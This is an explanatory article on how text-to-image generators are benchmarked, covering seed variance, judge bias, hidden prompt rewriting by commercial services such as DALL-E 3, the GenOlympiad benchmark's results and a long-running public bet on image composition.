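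The prompts should also be new to the generators. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open generator, warns that popular test prompts and near copies of them often end up in training data. A generator may then do well on the original wording and badly on a small variation. This would look like sensitivity to wording, even though the gap arose because training on the prompt had inflated the original score.

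Testers can use the same seeds to compare two wordings on one generator. A shared seed has little value for comparing two generators, because each turns the seed's noise into a picture differently, so testers can match only the number of pictures.

GenEval's average score, taken over more than 2,000 pictures per generator, varied by only one or two points between sets of seeds. Smaller tests vary more. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates, from a pair of runs, that one picture per prompt gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2 klein. Using four pictures per prompt reduces these to 0.6 and 1.2. If two models each have a standard error of 2.4 points, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.4, so a single run can't confirm the gains of two or three points that papers often report.

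The judge and its version also have to stay the same. Kamath and colleagues recommend open models because OpenAI can change or withdraw a model such as GPT-4o. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) adds that a judge may be biased when it grades pictures from a related family of models or applies a marking scheme it wrote itself. A second judge from another family, or a sample of human labels for each generator and type of failure, would help detect this bias.

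A comparison that meets all these conditions still measures only general weakness unless it includes paired prompts. Kamath and colleagues give a suitable pair when they say that a controllable generator should be able to draw both "a brown dog and a black cat" and "a black dog and a brown cat". But GenEval 2 combines its words at random, so it doesn't systematically test both prompts in such a pair.

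## Commercial generators that rewrite the prompt

To compare generators fairly, testers need to give each one the same words, but they can't always do this with commercial services that use a language model to rewrite the prompt. The rewriting may correct a small mistake, making the change in wording seem harmless. It may also introduce a difference that the user never typed.

### Seven words become 54

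DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, doesn't receive ChatGPT users' prompts directly (Willison, *Now add a walrus*, 2023). According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 turns the user's request into the prompt that DALL-E 3 receives, adding details if the request is vague. It also removes the names of public figures, makes branded objects generic and specifies attributes for people.

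OpenAI also rewrites prompts that developers send through its programming interface. In OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?*, the seven-word prompt "An infinite, uniform grid of tessellated cubes" becomes 54 words long. The new version describes the cubes as "painted carefully" but the image as digitally rendered. In Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for customers who used DALL-E 3 through Microsoft, the rewrite adds a sunset, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier to a request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline.

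Rewriting can keep a change to the prompt from affecting the picture if the language model recognises what the user meant. A mistyped "rde ball" could reach the generator as "red ball". Rewriting can also hide a weakness in the generator. OpenAI tested a scene with a female violinist and a male guitarist, changing only the word that described the guitarist. When he was described as "Asian", the violinist tended to look Asian too, but "African" had no such effect on her. If the rewritten prompt also describes the violinist, the guitarist's description is less likely to affect how she looks.

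OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting may change a prompt's meaning. Early versions of the system sometimes added people to a scene or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. A judge who compared such a picture with the user's original prompt would count an error, even if DALL-E 3 had drawn exactly what GPT-4's rewritten prompt described.

The overall success rate therefore depends on two steps. If r stands for one possible rewritten version, then

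P(correct | user's prompt) = Σ_r P(r | user's prompt) · P(correct | r)

Suppose a user asks for a shelf with few books, and the rewriter keeps the word "few" 70 per cent of the time. If the generator succeeds on 80 per cent of pictures when the prompt contains "few" and 10 per cent when it doesn't, the overall success rate is 59 per cent. The other 41 per cent fail, and 27 of those 41 percentage points come from rewrites that dropped the word. Someone who saw only the pictures would probably blame the generator for every failure.

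### Trying to switch it off

OpenAI told developers that they couldn't disable the rewriting but could limit it by putting instructions in the prompt. In *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user shares a recommended wording that tells the language model to add no detail and use the prompt "AS-IS". The user found it worked fairly well, though some prompts still changed.

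Microsoft also says the rewriting is not deterministic, so the same prompt can produce different rewritten prompts. The service returns the rewritten prompt along with the picture, so testers can check it, as Fu and colleagues did, instead of relying on the instruction alone. Uncontrolled rewriting may have affected both DALL-E 3's mismatch rate in MetaLogic and its failures on MultiMon's prompts.

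A test of the image generator itself has to bypass the rewriter so that the generator gets the user's exact words, but a test of what customers receive should include the rewriting. Conwell and colleagues tested negation both ways and got very different results from the same generator.

Much less is known about newer services. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on 4 March 2026 and directs customers to OpenAI's GPT-Image models. Microsoft's guide says that a model that returns no revised prompt lacks the rewriting feature, but it doesn't list which GPT-Image models return one. Simonen and colleagues could not rule out hidden rewriting when they studied Midjourney's default images.

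A language model can also be part of the generator. Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, for example, uses one model to interpret text and to produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces words. Such a system may have no separate rewritten prompt for a tester to inspect.

One result from the trial prompts for *GenOlympiad*, a 2026 benchmark of very difficult prompts, hints at reasoning before drawing. The prompt asked for three 100 ml cups after eight seconds under taps running at 0, 3 and 10 ml per second, so the cups should hold 0, 24 and 80 ml. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 drew the levels correctly and Seedream, a generator from ByteDance, did not. *GenOlympiad* rejected the prompt as too easy to get around, because a language model could do the arithmetic and put the answer into a simpler description. OpenAI's service may have done this, but one correct picture isn't enough to tell.

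### Nine kinds of difficult task

GenOlympiad has 801 prompts, with a median length of 169 words. The table gives an example of each type of task, along with the strict scores. These count a picture as correct only if it meets every hard requirement. Nano Banana Pro is Google's popular name for Gemini 3 Pro Image.

| Type of task | Example | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | Seedream 5.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
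| Text | Twelve lines of rhyme, each ending in "-ation" | 41.5 | 30.4 | 19.0 |
| Against common sense | A football team celebrates coming last | 27.8 | 23.0 | 24.1 |
| Symbols | A molecule drawn from its chemical code | 25.6 | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| World knowledge | The right time difference between two countries | 10.5 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| Physics | Water jets from different heights landing in different places | 13.1 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
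| Quantity and precision | Exactly 35 objects | 17.1 | 13.2 | 10.4 |
| Space and 3D | A scene in three-point perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 9.9 |
| Hidden calculation | 23 dice that add up to 131 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 20.8 |
| Consistency | The same hat and rings throughout a comic | 24.4 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| All tasks, strict | | 23.9 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| All tasks, relaxed | | 40.0 | 29.6 | 28.4 |

For the dice, a vision-language model first answers easy questions, such as whether the top faces are visible. If any answer is no, the picture scores zero. Two hard questions then cover the number of dice and their total. The strict score requires both to be right, while the relaxed score gives partial credit according to the weight of each question. If the number of dice carried 40 per cent of the weight and only the total was wrong, the picture would score 40 on the relaxed scale and 0 on the strict one.

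The vision-language model draws a box around each die, checks the boxes and reads the faces, and an ordinary program then counts and adds. On 117 hard questions that needed this kind of marking, the method raised agreement with people from 68.4 to 91.5 per cent.

If the marking fails repeatedly, the researchers remove the task from that generator's score. This happened more often with weaker generators, sometimes because their lettering was unreadable or expected objects were missing. Those are failures by the generator, so the published scores are probably too high for the weakest generators.

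The researchers' choice of tasks may also have put OpenAI's generators at a disadvantage. They instructed a language model, Claude Opus 5, to write prompts like those GPT-Image-2 had failed and to avoid the kinds it had solved. In eight of the nine published examples of what to avoid, GPT-Image-2 was right and Seedream was wrong. The researchers then kept only tasks on which five generators, including GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-1.5, did poorly overall. If GPT-Image-2.5 has inherited its predecessors' weaknesses, these steps lowered its score more than Nano Banana Pro's.

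The tiny difference between GPT-Image-2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro needs no such explanation. When the researchers gave GPT-Image-2.5 all the prompts a second time, its strict score changed from 14.9 to 14.2. Scores for individual task types changed much more, with symbols falling from 20.5 to 13.5 and world knowledge rising from 6.8 to 11.5. The prompts and the generator were the same both times, so a five-point gap in one row of the table may be due to chance.

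### One rewriter doubles the score and another does not

The researchers also had two language models rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. PromptEnhancer-32B was built to rewrite prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model from OpenAI. The generator and the scoring method stayed the same.

| Type of task | Original prompts | PromptEnhancer-32B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30.4 | 26.9 | 62.2 |
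| Against common sense | 23.0 | 21.3 | 33.0 |
| Symbols | 20.5 | 19.8 | 30.4 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.8 |
| Physics | 8.1 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 16.7 | 24.3 |
| Space and 3D | 18.4 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Hidden calculation | 6.5 | 15.2 | 55.8 |
| Consistency | 9.8 | 11.0 | 27.2 |
| All tasks, strict | 14.9 | 15.1 | 33.0 |
| All tasks, relaxed | 29.6 | 28.4 | 48.9 |

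The rise from 14.9 to 33.0 is far larger than the change between the two ordinary runs, so chance can't explain it. In many of the failures, GPT-Image-2.5 was able to draw the required picture but needed a more useful description, which GPT-5.6 Sol supplied. The researchers had tried to leave out tasks that a language model could solve by rewriting, but the largest gain was still in hidden calculation, where the rewriter can work out the answer and state it.

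The researchers' table shows no gain on spatial tasks, although they describe the gain as very limited. The strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, and the relaxed score from 34.6 to 34.3. With about 90 tasks of each type on average, the fall in the strict score could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol draw the pictures itself by writing a web page in code, which helps explain why results differed between calculation and spatial tasks. Its strict score for hidden calculation was 53.3, almost the same as when it rewrote prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. On spatial tasks, it scored 28.2 with code and 12.5 through the image generator. GPT-5.6 Sol seems able to work out more of the correct layout than it could get GPT-Image-2.5 to draw from a description. Code also lets it set exact coordinates, which prose does not.

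Coding was the most accurate method overall, with a strict score of 40.5 for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-4.1 rated the coded pictures as less attractive, giving those from both coding models 4.61 out of 10 for appearance, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5's pictures.

These results concern long prompts and complete rewrites, but they also matter for tests of small changes, such as adding a word or two. A service with a strong rewriter may look less sensitive to wording than one with a weak rewriter or none, even if their image models are equally good.

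### A pentagonal figure instead of the Moon

Even when a rewriter adds detail to a prompt, the generator may still draw a familiar thing as it usually looks. Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, using things of which only one exists. They listed ten celestial objects, 13 landmarks and nine works of art, and had ChatGPT suggest properties that contradict their usual appearance. This gave them 504 prompts, including "Knitted Mona Lisa" and "Octagon-shaped Earth".

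Nano Banana Pro's average VQAScore was 0.819, compared with 0.625 for Stable Diffusion 3. Nano Banana Pro scored highest on landmarks (0.84) and lowest on celestial objects (0.79). These scores are averages of a model's probabilities, not percentages of correct pictures, and VQAScore accepted many wrong pictures in FineGRAIN.

For "Pentagon-shaped Moon", Nano Banana Pro drew a pentagonal figure that wasn't recognisably the Moon. For "Paisley-patterned Pyramids of Giza", it drew the pyramids but spread the pattern over the whole picture, which is a binding error. Won and colleagues chose these two as examples of failure and don't report how often either kind occurred.

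They could investigate the cause in Stable Diffusion, because they had access to its text encoders. If Y is the prompt, c_h the output of an encoder's early layer and c_f its final output, then

I(Y; c_h) ≥ I(Y; c_f)

where I measures how much information one thing carries about another. Later layers work only from what earlier ones pass on, so they can lose information about the prompt but can't recover it. This doesn't prove that they lose the unusual property in particular. To test that, Won and colleagues mixed some of the first layer's output back in during the early steps of drawing:

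new text vectors = c_f + 0.2 · c_h

Stable Diffusion 3's average score rose from 0.625 to 0.707. The score rose from 0.525 to 0.716 for landmarks in unusual materials, but only from 0.514 to 0.565 for celestial objects in unusual shapes. The encoder therefore seems to cause part of the problem, but a smaller part for shapes. Nobody outside Google can try the same change on Nano Banana Pro.

### Five prompts from 2022 to 2025

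New benchmarks usually come with new prompts, which makes it hard to follow progress over several years. One informal record used the same five prompts throughout. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor 100 dollars that image generators would be able to combine objects as instructed by June 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms and his account of the result. The prompts asked for:

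- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth;
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat;
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail;
- an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick;
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, in pixel art.

Each generator had ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail.

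| Date | Generator | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then professional raters |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 | Professional raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Professional raters |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Gwern, the judge named in the bet |

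Alexander first claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, and raters at Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI output, accepted only the picture with the cat. Judges also disagreed about Imagen 3. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives it four passes out of five, based on only four pictures per prompt. Alexander gave a similar set three passes because the fox had no lipstick.

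In the 2024 test, DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine pictures out of ten and the farmer in two, but both counted equally as passes. This rule favours a generator that succeeds only occasionally. A generator that drew each scene correctly 10 per cent of the time would have a 65 per cent chance of passing any given prompt and about a 77 per cent chance of winning the bet. GPT-4o did better than the rule required, since Alexander reports that it got every picture right on the first try.

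The 2024 raters found no correct picture among Midjourney's 50. Most of its astronaut pictures merged the astronaut with the fox, and several of its cat pictures merged the cat with the man. This is direct evidence of subject fusion in Midjourney, and nobody had selected the prompts for failing on Stable Diffusion. GPT-4 probably rewrote the prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, though Surge AI doesn't say how it sent them.

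In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agrees that Alexander won but disputes his claim that AI has mastered this kind of composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so they or close copies could have entered the training data. Marcus, who had tested DALL-E 2 in 2022, gave GPT-4o a new prompt for five figures on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row.

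His new prompt is also much harder than the five old ones, so GPT-4o's failure on it doesn't show that the model had memorised those five. GPT-4o succeeded on another of his prompts, for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That is some evidence against memorisation, though the prompt resembles the one about the farmer. A closer test would swap the details of an old prompt, for instance by giving the lipstick to the astronaut instead of the fox.

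Alexander asked GPT-4o for a fox that wore lipstick, held a red basketball, read a newspaper with a given headline and had a raven on its shoulder carrying a key. GPT-4o didn't get it quite right, though it had drawn most of these details correctly in separate pictures. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, but says he can't prove it. On GenOlympiad, which tests GPT-4o's image generation under the name GPT-Image-1, it had a strict score of only 5.2.

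### Testing a service from outside

Closed services make it hard to repeat an experiment, as an August 2026 comparison illustrates. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, had a language model rate 7,009 descriptions of photographs for difficulty and selected 48 of the hardest. Four commercial services each produced one picture per description. GPT-5.4-Pro wrote a weighted checklist for each picture, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked it:

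score = max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points possible) × 100

One prompt asked for a mailbox in the shape of a car. FLUX.2 earned 44 of 54 points but lost 17 for errors such as a post passing through a tyre, so its final score was 27 out of 54, or 50%.

| Generator | Average over 48 prompts | Car-shaped mailbox | Four swimmers on blocks 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) | 84.8 | 100.0 | 43.8 |
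| FLUX.2 | 82.3 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 65.7 | 25.5 | 57.7 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 63.3 | 86.8 | 13.7 |

The order of the generators changes completely between the two examples. Some of that may be chance, because each prompt was used for only one picture. Abdoli and colleagues set no seed, so they can't reproduce the pictures. They don't report how much the scores varied, but if the gap between Gemini and FLUX.2 had a standard deviation of 20 points from prompt to prompt, its average would have a standard error of 2.9. The measured gap of 2.5 points could then easily be chance. The gap of about 17 points between FLUX.2 and Ideogram is much harder to explain by chance, although the researchers note that the model that scored the pictures comes from the same family as the winning generator.

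The effects of small prompt changes are especially hard to test without control over the seed. OpenAI's list of settings for DALL-E 3 has no seed, so a tester can't give two wordings the same starting noise. The tester has to compensate with many more requests, each of which returns a single picture.

Some requests produce no picture because a content filter refuses them. Abdoli and colleagues excluded prompts that a provider's filter had refused, but don't say how many there were or which services refused them. This keeps the prompts identical across the four services, but the results don't cover requests that one service would draw and another would refuse. A small change of wording can determine whether a prompt is refused before anything is drawn. OpenAI found that "red liquid" could get a picture where its filters might have stopped "blood".

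A filter can also change the picture after generation starts. If OpenAI's software flagged a DALL-E 3 picture as too sexual, it resubmitted the prompt with a setting that steered the new picture away from such content. A tester would see only the second picture and might attribute the filter's effect to the prompt.

Providers can also change a service between two tests. OpenAI adjusted DALL-E 3's rewriting instructions before launch after finding that early pictures of people mostly showed young white women. OpenAI also tested a second round of rewriting, which followed its guidelines better, but left it out partly because it slowed the service. A provider could add such a step later without changing the image generator or its name. Researchers who compare two wordings should therefore send both over the same period, in random order.

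If the prompts and pictures were published, others could at least check the judgements after a service has changed. Perle, the company where Abdoli and colleagues work, keeps the 48 prompts, the pictures and the marks, and offers them on request. The researchers also considered a fifth generator but excluded it without naming it or explaining why.
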